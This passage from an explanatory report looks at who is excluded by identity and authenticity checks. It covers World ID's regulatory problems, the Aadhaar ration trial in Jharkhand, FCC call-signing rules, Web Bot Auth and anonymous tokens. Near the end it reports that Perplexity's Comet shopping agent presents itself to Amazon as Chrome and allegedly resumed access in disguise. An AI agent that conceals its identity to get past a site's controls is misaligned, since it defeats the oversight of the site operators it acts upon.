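| Kenya | The government suspended enrolment in August 2023. In May 2025, the High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data | Inadequate assessment of the privacy risks, and consent influenced by a cryptocurrency reward |
| Spain and Portugal | Temporary bans in March 2024 | Collection of children's data, poor information, and difficulty withdrawing consent or deleting data |
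| Hong Kong | An order to stop scanning in May 2024 | Unnecessary and excessive collection of face and iris images, which the company could keep for up to ten years |
| Brazil | A ban on paying people for scans in January 2025 | Payment could undermine free consent, especially among people in need |

These decisions concerned how the company obtained the scans and what it did with the data, and none rested on a finding that the Orb fails to tell people apart. Payment was a particular problem because somebody who needs money may accept a privacy risk that a richer person would refuse. People enrolled this way might get a useful credential, but the company would also be testing its system on them.

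A person's right to have their data deleted conflicts with the one-per-person rule. If the system deletes an iris code completely, its owner can enrol again and get a second credential, so preventing this requires keeping some of the data. In December 2024, the data protection authority in Bavaria, which supervises the company in the European Union, ordered it to provide a proper deletion procedure. The company appealed, arguing that it had made the codes anonymous by splitting them into encrypted shares held by different organisations. Any issuer that uses biometrics to check uniqueness will face the same conflict.

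### Who lacks identification

The World Bank's Identification for Development (ID4D) programme produces the most widely used count of people without official identification. It estimated the number at about 850 million for 2021 and has more recently put it at around 800 million. Most of these people live in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. About half are children, many of whom never had their births registered. Among adults in low-income countries, women were about eight percentage points less likely than men to have an ID.

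Not all of the 800 million people without identity documents are potential Reddit users. Young children don't need accounts, and many of the adults probably don't use the internet much. A document check on a particular website could therefore turn away far fewer than 800 million people today, but that number could rise as more people without documents get online or more essential services move there.

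The count also leaves out many people who would fail an online check because their document is lost or not accepted, or their name or appearance has changed. The World Bank has separately estimated that roughly 2.8 billion people have no government-recognised digital identity usable for secure online transactions. Many of them have a physical document but cannot prove online that it is theirs.

Identity documents don't help people who can't photograph them clearly or whose phones are too old for the app. A shared family phone is also a poor place to keep a credential that is supposed to represent one person.

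Other people have identity documents and a phone but good reason not to show them. A Reddit user may be describing an abusive partner, an illness or wrongdoing at work. In his June post, Huffman argued that pseudonymity can make people safer and more candid. An anonymous credential could hide such users' identities from the site, but only if they trust it enough to use it. They can't easily inspect the cryptography, and a leak could hurt them much more than losing the account would.

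These groups need different fallbacks. Vouching could help a person without papers, and an in-person check could help someone without a phone. A person hiding from an abuser may find both dangerous and prefer an account with a tight rate limit. A site whose only fallback is another kind of document check barely widens access.

### Stricter checks on food rations in Jharkhand

Websites publish little about whom their checks exclude, but economists have measured such exclusion in a welfare programme. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied subsidised food rations in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, where households collect them each month from local shops. The state wanted to require shops to check fingerprints against Aadhaar, India's national system of biometric identity numbers, before handing over the food.

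The researchers worked with the state to introduce the requirement in stages across 132 administrative blocks, home to about 15 million beneficiaries. They chose 87 blocks at random to start early and used the other 45 as the comparison group. Because the choice was random, a later difference between the groups was probably due to the check and not to, say, better-run shops in the early blocks.

In the early blocks, a household could collect food only if at least one member's Aadhaar number was linked to its ration card. About 23 per cent of households had no such link beforehand. Some people in these households had an Aadhaar number but had never linked it to the card, so they could be missing from the new system even though they had the identity it was meant to check.

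By itself, the requirement did not measurably reduce leakage, the gap between the food the government supplied and the food beneficiaries received. It increased the average household's cost of collecting rations, including time and wasted trips, by about 7 rupees, or 17 per cent. Households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number received about 10 per cent less in benefits.

A loss of 10 per cent among 23 per cent of households is only about 2.3 per cent when averaged over all households. An official looking at the total could easily have missed it or put it down to chance. The researchers found the loss because they had recorded which households lacked a link before the check began.

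The check probably failed to reduce leakage because most of the fraud wasn't identity fraud. A shopkeeper could confirm a customer's fingerprint, give them less grain than they were due and keep the rest. In terms of the earlier formula for challenges, the state had added the burdens of effort, c, and failure, fC, through a check that prevented almost none of the harm.

Leakage fell sharply later, when the state started using the electronic transaction records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Shops that were supposed to have stock left over received less. Benefits also fell significantly, as some shops passed the shortage on to their customers. The researchers had no unaffected comparison group for this stage, so they could show only that these changes coincided with the reform, which is weaker evidence than the experiment provides.

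### What applies to online checks

The Jharkhand trial gives some reason to doubt that a precise identity check will reduce abuse in general. Before adopting one, a website should know how much of its problem comes from people with multiple accounts. A limit of one account per person could hinder a sockpuppet campaign, in which a few people pretend to be many. It would do much less to stop someone who harasses others from one account, or a company that pays thousands of real people to post praise.

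The null result on fraud doesn't apply directly to Reddit. Bots and duplicate accounts are closer to identity fraud than short-weighing grain is, so a personhood credential would address more of the problem on Reddit than fingerprint checks addressed in Jharkhand. A program can also create accounts far faster than anyone could collect extra rations in person. The trial doesn't provide an estimate of how many bots would pass an online check.

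Its evidence on exclusion is more relevant, though the percentages would differ. The ration households were already on a government list, which made it possible to find those without a link and ask what had happened to them. A website often has no information about someone who leaves at the verification page, and may count that person as a bot it has stopped. Losing food is much more serious than losing a discussion account, but the comparison is closer when the website handles job applications or public benefits.

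A platform such as Reddit could borrow the trial's design by letting a random sample of flagged accounts skip the check for a while and comparing them with those that had to verify. It could measure how much spam each group posted and how many accounts fell silent, then ask moderators to review the silent ones without knowing which group they came from. This would let some bots operate for longer, so the sample would have to be small and exclude accounts that were clearly causing harm.

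## Unsigned telephone calls under caller ID authentication

Reddit wrote its own rule and asks for proof only from accounts that look automated. In 2019, by contrast, Congress ordered American telephone carriers to attest the calls they put onto modern networks, mainly to stop spoofing, in which a caller displays a number that belongs to somebody else, such as a bank. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the telephone network, wrote the detailed rules. Nearly seven years later, only a little over half of calls seem to arrive with a signature the receiving carrier can check, and the FCC is considering whether to make carriers block many of the others.

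### How carriers sign calls

The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards it combines. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed changes to the rules, describes how it works:

1. The originating carrier, which puts the call onto the network, decides how much it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number.
2. It writes a short record containing the number, its own name and one of three attestation levels, signs the record, and attaches it to the message that sets up the call.
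3. Any carriers in between pass the record along.
4. The receiving carrier looks up the originating carrier's public key, checks the signature, and compares the number in the record with the one the call displays.

To sign calls, a carrier needs a certificate from one of 11 approved companies, which issue them only to carriers that an industry body has authorised. A website visitor without a token can sometimes get one, but a caller never holds a credential and depends on their carrier to sign the call and on every other carrier along the route to preserve the signature.

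| Level | What the signing carrier claims |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call onto the network, knows the customer, and has verified that the customer may use the number |
| B (partial) | It put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the right to the number |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, as with many calls from abroad, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B |

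No attestation level means that anybody wants the call or that a human is speaking. A company that legitimately rents a number and uses it to play a recorded sales pitch can receive an A. A signature mainly helps with accountability, because it identifies a carrier that investigators can ask about the call.

The levels also depend on the carrier's honesty and care. The FCC found that the carrier Lingo Telecom had given an A to 3,978 robocalls that used a spoofed number and an AI-generated voice imitating President Biden. Lingo had simply accepted its customer's assurance that it was entitled to the numbers it used.

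### Deadlines and extensions

The TRACED Act of 2019 required carriers to deploy STIR/SHAKEN on their internet-protocol (IP) networks by 30 June 2021, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). The FCC could extend the deadline for undue hardship, but a carrier with an extension had to run a programme to reduce illegal robocalls.

Small carriers, those with 100,000 lines or fewer, had until June 2023 to start signing calls. The FCC reasoned that signing would cost them a lot relative to their revenue, that few vendors offered them suitable products, and that they served only a small part of the public. It later moved the deadline up to June 2022 for small carriers that sell service over other companies' connections, because it considered them likely sources of illegal robocalls. The earlier deadline applied to the whole group, so honest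 resellers also lost a year.

Two hardship extensions remain. One covers carriers that cannot get the authorisation needed for a certificate. The FCC proposed ending it in May 2026, after its staff found 338 carriers claiming it, about 3 per cent of those in the FCC's database, and judged that none had properly explained why they qualified. The other covers small satellite carriers, only nine of which have claimed it. The FCC had also planned to end this extension. The Satellite Industry Association urged it to drop or revise that plan a week before the FCC adopted its proposal, and the adopted text asks for comments instead.

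Whether or not calls are signed, carriers may accept them directly only from carriers listed in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, which had more than 11,000 filings in July 2026. *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FCC has removed over 1,400 companies since January 2025. In November 2026 it removed eight that had ignored requests to help trace suspected illegal calls, and gave other carriers two days to stop taking their traffic. This policy treats carriers as suspect by default, and any law-abiding customers of those eight companies would have had their calls refused too.

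### Signatures lost on older networks

Signatures can travel only over IP networks, and some carriers still use older, non-IP switching equipment. A call that crosses such equipment loses its signature, even if the caller and the person answering both use modern carriers. *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, from the Cloud Communications Alliance, a trade group for internet-based phone companies, describes this as a leading cause of unsigned calls.

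The TRACED Act exempts older networks until a signing method for them is developed and reasonably available. In April 2025 the FCC proposed criteria for deciding when that has happened, and a two-year deadline for carriers to upgrade to IP or adopt an alternative method. That proposal was still pending in May 2026, when the FCC made two more. One would forbid carriers from deliberately sending a call over an older network when they could use an IP route. The other would require intermediate carriers to sign any unsigned call that reaches them from an older network before passing it on over IP.

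Some of this routing may be deliberate. ACA International, which represents debt collectors, and other groups told the FCC that scammers choose older connections to remove signatures. But carriers also choose routes because they are cheap, and callers have no say in the choice. The FCC (2026) has adopted rules that let carriers retire copper lines faster, which should shrink the problem whether or not the agency settles on a signing method for older networks.

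### How many calls arrive signed

TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, publishes the most regular figures. They come from hundreds of carriers that use its products, so they may not represent the whole network. The company also benefits when more carriers sign calls.

| Month | Share of calls arriving signed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49% |
| September 2025 | 38.0% |
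| April 2026 | 42.3% |
| July 2026 | 54.3% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% |

The August figure, from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), is the highest the company has recorded. Its separate figures for levels A, B and C add up to only 47.5 per cent of calls, and the company does not explain the difference.

Signing is much more common between large carriers. TNS (2025), a company that sells call analytics to carriers, reported that 84 per cent of calls between the biggest US providers carried verified signatures in the first half of 2025. It also found that the share of signed calls outside that group had fallen by nearly a quarter during 2024. A missing signature may therefore be better evidence of the size of the carriers involved than of anything about the caller.

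There is less evidence on how many robocalls carry signatures. The closest figure comes from ZipDX, a conference-call company that has pressed the FCC for stricter rules. ZipDX looked at tracebacks, in which investigators follow a suspected illegal call from carrier to carrier, and found that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65 per cent of them. The FCC infers that the other 35 per cent were unsigned.

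The earlier ratio for websites, which divides the share of bad traffic without a credential by the share of good traffic without one, shows how little this supports suspicion of unsigned calls. Illegal calls are a small part of the total, so the unsigned share of all calls can stand in for that of legal calls. That share was 57.7 per cent in April 2026, so the ratio was 35 divided by 57.7, or about 0.6. Taken literally, a missing signature made a call slightly less likely to be illegal.

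That comparison is rough because ZipDX counted signatures at the start of the route and TransNexus at the end, and because investigators may find signed calls easier to trace. But even if half of the signed illegal calls lost their signatures on the way, the ratio would rise only to about 1.2, compared with 19 on the hypothetical site where 95 per cent of people had credentials.

The attestation level is more informative. In August, TransNexus's software identified 1.6 per cent of A-level calls as robocalls, compared with 3.8 per cent at level B and 7.8 per cent at level C. Some of these robocalls were presumably lawful, such as appointment reminders. Even if all of them were unlawful, a carrier that blocked every C-level call would block about 12 other calls for each robocall.

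Many robocalls nevertheless carry an A. Multiplying the August rates by the number of calls at each level suggests that about 39 per cent of signed robocalls had one. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, put the figure for illegal calls at 48 per cent. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Banks have an interest in tighter rules, and Numeracle would gain business from them, but the FCC accepts that improper signing is widespread. Improper signing makes an A less informative.

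### What carriers may do with an unsigned call

FCC rules let a receiving carrier block calls based on "reasonable analytics", which must consider signature information where it is available. A missing signature is not enough by itself to justify blocking under these rules. The TRACED Act also told the FCC to make sure that carriers did not unreasonably block calls from companies with an extension just because they could not sign their calls. Around half of calls arrive unsigned, so a carrier that blocked them all would quickly lose its customers.

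A missing signature can still contribute to a "spam likely" label. The receiving carrier, or an analytics company working for it, combines the signature and its attestation level with other evidence, such as how many calls a number makes, how short they are and how many people complain. An unsigned call from a number with a normal history may ring as usual, while one from a new number that dials hundreds of people a day may arrive with a warning or not at all. Signing errors can also cause wrong labels. T-Mobile told the FCC that forwarded calls sometimes arrive without the proper information, and that analytics systems then wrongly block or label them.

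In May 2026, the FCC proposed requiring intermediate and receiving carriers to block any unsigned call that displays a US number and reaches them directly over an IP connection. The FCC calls unsigned IP calls "presumptively unlawful". Emergency and other public-safety calls would be exempt, as would calls arriving from older networks. Carriers that bring in calls from abroad would not have to block unsigned calls.

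The FCC's case for blocking unsigned calls depends on its other proposals. If every IP carrier must sign its own calls, and every intermediate carrier must sign calls it receives from older networks, an unsigned call should appear on an IP connection only when a carrier has broken the rules. This is a stronger reason for suspicion than websites usually have when a visitor lacks a credential, because the law would have made call signatures nearly universal. But callers who did nothing wrong could have their calls blocked because of a carrier's violation. The FCC has asked how many legitimate calls the rule would block, which suggests that it doesn't know.

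Under the rule, many calls that now arrive unsigned would instead arrive with a C, the level with the highest robocall rate, because an intermediate carrier can give only a C to a call from a caller it doesn't know. These calls would get past the mandatory block, but analytics would still screen them. The FCC also asks whether to forbid carriers from blocking A-level calls or labelling them as spam. That would protect honest callers with good carriers, but it would make a false A more valuable.

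The blocking rules may change again. On 24 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *FCC Proposes Tougher Robocall Blocking* that the FCC had proposed expanding the use of blocking technology.

### Deaf callers and callers who need privacy

People who are deaf or have speech disabilities often make calls through a relay service. In a video relay call, the caller signs to an interpreter, who speaks to the person at the other end. The relay company usually depends on another carrier to place the outgoing call.

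Several relay companies told the FCC that they cannot obtain authorisation to sign calls. Hamilton Relay said it does not file one required form, because it collects no revenue from users, and is not eligible for the required company code. Convo, a video relay company, said its carrier planned to give its users' calls a C-level attestation and that it had no commercially feasible way to change this. It feared that other carriers would block the calls or mark them as spam.

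Video relay users must register, certify that they are eligible and have their identity and address verified, which is more than many telephone customers must do. Their calls would be trusted less because their provider does not fit the categories in the signing system. Sorenson, another relay company, wants the FCC to require an A for all calls from certified relay services. Convo suggests letting relay companies use their FCC certification to qualify for signing. The FCC is considering both ideas but asks whether bad actors could exploit an exception.

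Efforts to make signatures more reliable also affect people who want privacy. A carrier can honestly give a call an A-level attestation only if it knows the customer, and in April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on requiring carriers to collect and verify more identity information. Depending on what proof the FCC accepts, this could make it harder for people without documents to get a phone line. An earlier proposal would require carriers that show a call's A-level status on the recipient's phone to also show the caller's verified identity. According to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary, the FCC asked how to protect domestic violence shelters and people who dial *67 to hide their number. A shelter may be willing to identify itself to its carrier but still need to keep its name off an abuser's phone screen.

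### Redress for blocked callers

A wrongly blocked caller has more formal rights than someone a website turns away. FCC rules require a carrier that blocks calls to publish a single point of contact for complaints and to handle them without charge. If the dispute concerns signature information, the carrier must provide an update within 24 hours and resolve the matter within a reasonable time. If it finds it blocked the calls by mistake, it must promptly stop blocking them. It must also return an error code when it blocks a call, so the caller's carrier can tell a blocked call from an unanswered one.

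The error code for a failed call is most useful to a business that monitors its failed calls and has somebody to pursue them. A person calling once about a job may never find out why the call failed, or which carrier to complain to. The code doesn't help with labels, because a call marked "spam likely" still goes through, and the caller knows only that nobody answered. Businesses can register their numbers with the main analytics companies to reduce the risk of being labeled, but few individuals would know to do so.

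A carrier that loses its authorisation to sign calls can also appeal the decision to the FCC, though none had done so by May 2026.

### Email's volume threshold

Email providers faced a similar forgery problem, but they require more proof from those who send more mail. Since February 2024, Gmail has required all senders to use either SPF, a published list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain, or DKIM, a cryptographic signature on each message. Anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts needs both, along with DMARC, a published policy that ties these checks to the address the reader sees. These bulk senders must also keep spam complaints low and let people unsubscribe from marketing with one click. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time but did not publish a volume threshold for bulk senders. In May 2025, Microsoft began requiring SPF,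 DKIM and DMARC from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and Hotmail.

The threshold spares a club with a newsletter, or somebody who runs their own mail server, from having to set up and maintain all the checks, where a small mistake can make legitimate mail disappear. They must still meet Gmail's basic requirement and pass ordinary spam filters. A spammer can stay below the threshold by spreading messages over many domains. A hundred domains sending 4,900 messages each would deliver 490,000 a day, but each domain costs money and has to build its own reputation. The threshold works against abuse that is profitable only in bulk, but is much weaker against a single forged message to a company's accountant. Telephone signing has no equivalent threshold, although illegal robocalls also depend on volume. Under the FCC's blocking proposal,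 a carrier would have to treat one unsigned call from a small company's customer the same as one of ten thousand from an automatic dialler.

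## Signatures for bots: Web Bot Auth

The FCC's blocking proposal covers calls from both people and machines. Web engineers have tried a narrower rule, in which only machines have to prove who runs them. Under Web Bot Auth, crawlers and other automated programs sign their requests, while ordinary browsers work as before. Reddit's labels for registered bots follow the same principle but apply only to accounts on Reddit, whereas any website can check a Web Bot Auth signature.

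### How a bot signs a request

Websites usually recognise a crawler by its IP address or by the name in its request header. Srinivasan (2026) points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* that any scraper can call itself Googlebot. IP addresses are harder to fake, but a site has to keep a list of them for each operator and update it whenever the operator moves to new machines.

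Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a signature instead. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Their scheme has four steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. The bot signs each request with the private key. It adds a header, Signature-Agent, that tells the site where to find the directory.
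3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site knows which operator sent the request and applies its rule for that operator.

A signature can cover the site's name and an expiry time, so someone who copies it can't use it on another site or after it expires.

Telephone carriers need a certificate from an approved company before they can sign calls, but a bot operator needs only a website. This makes signing easy, but no third party vouches for the operator. A spammer can register a new domain, publish a key there and send valid signatures. The operator of the site receiving the spam can trace it all to that domain and block it, but the spammer can register another.

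Sites need a way to learn about an operator they have never seen. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which each operator states its identity, its bot's purpose and how many requests to expect. The operator writes this file itself, so a site would still have to compare it with what the bot does.

### Progress towards a standard

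The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the scheme. The group's charter, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers search crawlers, web archivers, link checkers, AI training crawlers and AI agents that act for a user. The group planned to submit its technical specifications for approval in April 2026 and operational guidance in August.

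Web Bot Auth is behind schedule. According to notes from a November 2025 meeting in Montréal (IETF, 2025), several experienced engineers wanted the group to define the problem before discussing solutions, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. Kevin O'Connor expected the scheme's overall effect to be negative. Martin Thomson thought its purpose was to let bots build a reputation and earn better service.

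By June 2026, Meunier and Major had merged two earlier drafts into one. They first presented it as informational and then, in August, as a proposed standard. The IETF group adopted it on 1 September. It is still a first version, and the details may change.

Some large operators already sign requests from their platforms. In April, Cloudflare named OpenAI, Google, AWS and itself among them, but didn't say how much of their traffic is signed. Their crawlers make very large numbers of requests from known machines, so they lose little privacy by signing, and they gain more reliable access and protection from impostors.

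### What an unsigned request shows

Nottingham made the original case for the work in *Web Bot Auth Background and Context*. He divided visitors into bots with a cryptographic identity, bots without one, and humans, and insisted that browsers should need no changes. But humans' browsers and bots without an identity both send unsigned requests, and the working group's charter explicitly excludes techniques for telling them apart.

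Under Web Bot Auth, unlike device attestation, the denominator of the ratio in the earlier formula, the share of people without a credential, is always 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1. However popular signing becomes, a missing signature can't raise the probability that a visitor is a bot.

A missing signature may not make a visitor much safer to admit, either. Suppose that 100,000 of the invented site's 300,000 bots are harmless crawlers, and all of them start signing. The unsigned group then contains the 700,000 people and 200,000 abusive bots. Bots were 30 per cent of all visits and are now 22.2 per cent of unsigned ones. But the share of abusive bots has risen from 20 per cent to 22.2 because the harmless ones have left the group, and the site is no better at telling a person from an abusive bot.

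Signing can even lead a site to refuse more people. Suppose that all the bots and 20,000 of the people, mostly VPN users, arrive from data-centre addresses. As on the news page, refusing a person is nine times as bad as admitting an abusive bot. Suppose also that refusing a harmless crawler is as bad as refusing a person, because the crawler might bring in readers from a search engine.

| Policy for data-centre addresses | Cost of refusing them | Cost of admitting them | Cheaper choice |
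|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for everyone, no signatures | 120,000 × 9 = 1,080,000 | 200,000 | Admit |
| Signed crawlers exempt | 20,000 × 9 = 180,000 | 200,000 | Refuse |

Without signatures, the site tolerates the abusive bots because it doesn't want to lose the crawlers. Once signatures let it exempt the crawlers, it blocks everyone else at those addresses, including 20,000 readers whose behaviour hasn't changed. Sites can already exempt some large crawlers by address, so the effect would be smaller in practice. But VPN users currently get some protection from sharing addresses with harmless bots, and signatures remove it.

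### Defaults for crawlers

Cloudflare's July 2025 block on AI training crawlers is the best-known change of default, but it has little to do with signatures. It stops only crawlers that identify themselves honestly. A signature makes those crawlers easier to recognise and block.

Publishers had reason to want the block. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare Wades Into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation* reports that one large sports site received 13 million AI-bot visits a month but only 600 human users. In Cloudflare's announcement, Reddit's Steve Huffman endorsed the change and said that AI companies, search engines, researchers and everyone else who crawls the web "have to be who they say they are". That requirement would extend the burden of proof beyond AI companies.

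In 2026, Cloudflare began letting sites set separate policies for search, AI agents and AI training. It can copy these policies into a site's robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. The company also announced continuous checks on whether its verified bots respect that file and slow down when a server tells them to. A bot can therefore lose its standing through bad behaviour, which a signature alone would not reveal.

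Payment is the other new condition. In August, Cloudflare announced wallets for AI agents. Paid access now extends beyond crawlers to any caller, according to *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026). Identity is optional, so an agent might pay without saying who runs it. Cloudflare's system for charging visitors is still in a closed beta for sellers in the United States. By the end of September, the company was advertising tools to "decide who gets in, and charge for access" in *The Internet has a second audience* (Cloudflare, 2026).

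None of these changes makes a missing signature sufficient grounds for refusal. A site owner can still choose to refuse crawlers that lack one, and Cloudflare's list of verified bots makes it easy to decide which ones to exempt. The list has passed 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* (2026). Cloudflare generally advises sites to allow the bots on it.

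The critic Agent Community describes the programme as quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for everyone else. Operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes inactive bots until they become active again. Gmail has stricter requirements for people who send a lot of email, whereas a minimum traffic requirement for verified bots excludes those that send little. A student's crawler that visits a few hundred pages a month may do almost no harm and still be too small to qualify.

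### EFF's objection

In June 2026, EFF objected that cryptographic identification would let sites admit only bots that they had approved or that had paid. It accepted that AI crawlers can overwhelm sites, some of which can't afford more capacity, and it supported the working group's aim of protecting sites from overly aggressive bots. But it warned that sites could use the same signatures to exclude competitors, dissidents or anyone without a licence, and that researchers, archivists and startups would probably lose out.

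These groups would lose for different reasons. An archive could easily sign its requests, but might not be able to pay thousands of sites for permission to preserve their pages. A startup may also have no money for licences, and its new domain has no reputation. An established search engine has money and a reputation, and many sites want its visits.

Researchers who investigate a site face a harder problem, because signing tells the site who they are. A shop suspected of charging some customers more could refuse the researchers' crawler or show it different prices. IETF's *Mission Critical Web Data*, a set of slides opposing the scheme, predicts that sites will block their opponents, such as X blocking the Center for Countering Digital Hate or governments blocking watchdogs. It also warns that some sites already send false data to visitors they want to deter.

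Cloudflare had defended signing in April, before EFF's post. It presents signing as a choice for operators who value predictable access, and says that people should be able to stay anonymous without getting worse service. It also argues that restrictions such as blocked addresses and compulsory accounts already exist, and will spread if sites have no better way to manage automated traffic. It wants no single gatekeeper, and has proposed an open registry format so that any site can find and check bots' keys without relying on Cloudflare's list.

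The first point holds only while sites still admit unsigned crawlers. As more reputable operators sign, the remaining crawlers will look worse, as silent sellers do in the unraveling described earlier. The point about existing gates is true, but signatures may do little to prevent registration walls, because the scrapers that drive sites to build them are the least likely to sign. An open registry would weaken Cloudflare's control over the list, but each site could still refuse everyone it hadn't approved.

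The IETF group has promised guidance on how the scheme affects the openness of the web, and its charter requires it to consider the extra burden on bots and sites. The group can't dictate whom a site admits. It has also discussed Eric Rescorla's alternative, Anonymous Bot Authentication, which got as much time as the signature draft on the July agenda (IETF, 2026). If a bot could prove it had approval without naming its operator, an investigator might avoid special treatment, but somebody would still have to grant the approval.

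### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

Unlike a crawler, which works for the company that runs it, a shopping agent works for a customer who could have visited the site in person. The main practical question in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is whether such an agent has to identify itself. Perplexity is an AI company whose Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders.

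Perplexity's Comet browser identifies itself to Amazon as Chrome. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (2026), Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it in disguise. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity covertly accessed customers' accounts and created security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they don't look at its ads. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that Perplexity also argued that an agent directed to shop at Amazon acts no differently from a person using a browser.

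On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California barred Perplexity from using its agents on Amazon. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on Power Ventures, an earlier case in which a company kept using Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. Amazon had also sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against computer hacking, and its Californian equivalent.

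The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the ban and then overturned it on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the main reason was that the person who gives Comet a shopping task is the one who accesses Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably hasn't broken either law. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the lower court.

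The decision concerns who "accesses" a computer under two hacking laws. It doesn't establish that agents may pose as Chrome, and it doesn't order Amazon to admit them. Amazon can still try to detect and block Comet, and a signature would make that much easier. An agent's operator therefore has good reason not to sign as long as the sites its customers use are likely to block the agent.

The ruling may also depend on how Comet works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI lawsuits, quotes the court's description of the assistant, which takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. The user's own machine connects to Amazon, whereas Meta's Muse runs its browser on a rented cloud machine, so a court might find that Muse's operator has accessed the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses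 that the judges ruled on the facts presented.

### One agent, many users

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) discusses agents that run in the cloud. It uses Ezra, a human assistant who runs errands for four clients, to illustrate the problem. If one client uses her to guess passwords at a bank, the bank has no way to ban anyone but Ezra, so the other three lose their service too.

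Tor users have the same problem when they share an exit. A signature from the agent doesn't solve it, because the signature names the operator and not the user responsible. The IETF group has also ruled out authenticating users as part of its work. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, therefore propose that agents also carry some information about the user, and that sites ask for more of it when the stakes are higher. Biometric Update describes four levels:

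| Level | What the site can recognise | What it can do about abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The agent | Restrict the agent for all its users |
| Session | Requests from one user's current session | End that session |
| Account | The same user across sessions | Block or come to trust that user |
| Unique | The same person everywhere, through a government ID or World ID | Refuse that person even if they change agents |

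The session level is the most promising for people who want privacy. It lets a site stop one abusive user without identifying anyone or punishing the rest, which sites couldn't do with Tor. But an abuser can start a new session, so a site with persistent problems will want the account level. A bank may demand the unique level. People without identity documents would then be excluded, as described earlier, unless the bank let them log in without an agent.

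The operator would also have to act when a site reports an abusive user, much as email providers respond to reports of spam. Cloudflare plans to require evidence of such controls for verified status. This moves some of the burden from sites to the companies that profit from agents, and there is public support for that. In a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company, 65 per cent said they would hold the company behind an agent responsible for fraud.

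Cloudflare's position on agents has shifted since April, when it saw no meaningful difference between an AI assistant and a person booking concert tickets and said both needed anonymity. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, quotes the November post as requiring agents and their operators to be recognisable "because an Agent can do what no User could", such as working around the clock on many tasks at once. The two positions are compatible if a site can identify the agent while its user stays anonymous, as the two lowest levels allow.

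Cloudflare also argues that sites will soon be unable to block agents, because most traffic will come from them. Rijo notes that Cloudflare gives no current figure and no date. DataDome's September count suggests that browser-based agents still produce very little traffic, and Tools for Humanity says Amazon and JPMorgan Chase already block many agents. Both partners would benefit if sites chose identification over blocking, since Cloudflare sells the controls and World ID would qualify for the highest level.

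For now, the proposal is mostly a plan for future standards, and the coalition promoting it hasn't named its members. Cloudflare's customers can already see which personal agents visit, and can choose to block some of them only on pages with ads. An early-access product also lets customers block a single account that an agent has logged in to, without blocking the agent's other users. It identifies the account by a scrambled form of the user's ID. This works only after login, so it doesn't help a news site that lets people read without an account.

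## Anonymous tokens: Privacy Pass, Apple's Private Access Tokens and PACT

A search engine loses little by signing its requests, but a person reading the news over Tor or a VPN would lose their anonymity. Anonymous tokens let people show that they passed a check without showing who they are. Engineers first developed them for Tor users, and Apple built a version into its phones and computers in 2022. In June 2026, a group of browser makers and other companies announced a more ambitious design called PACT, short for Private Access Control Tokens.

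### One puzzle, many visits

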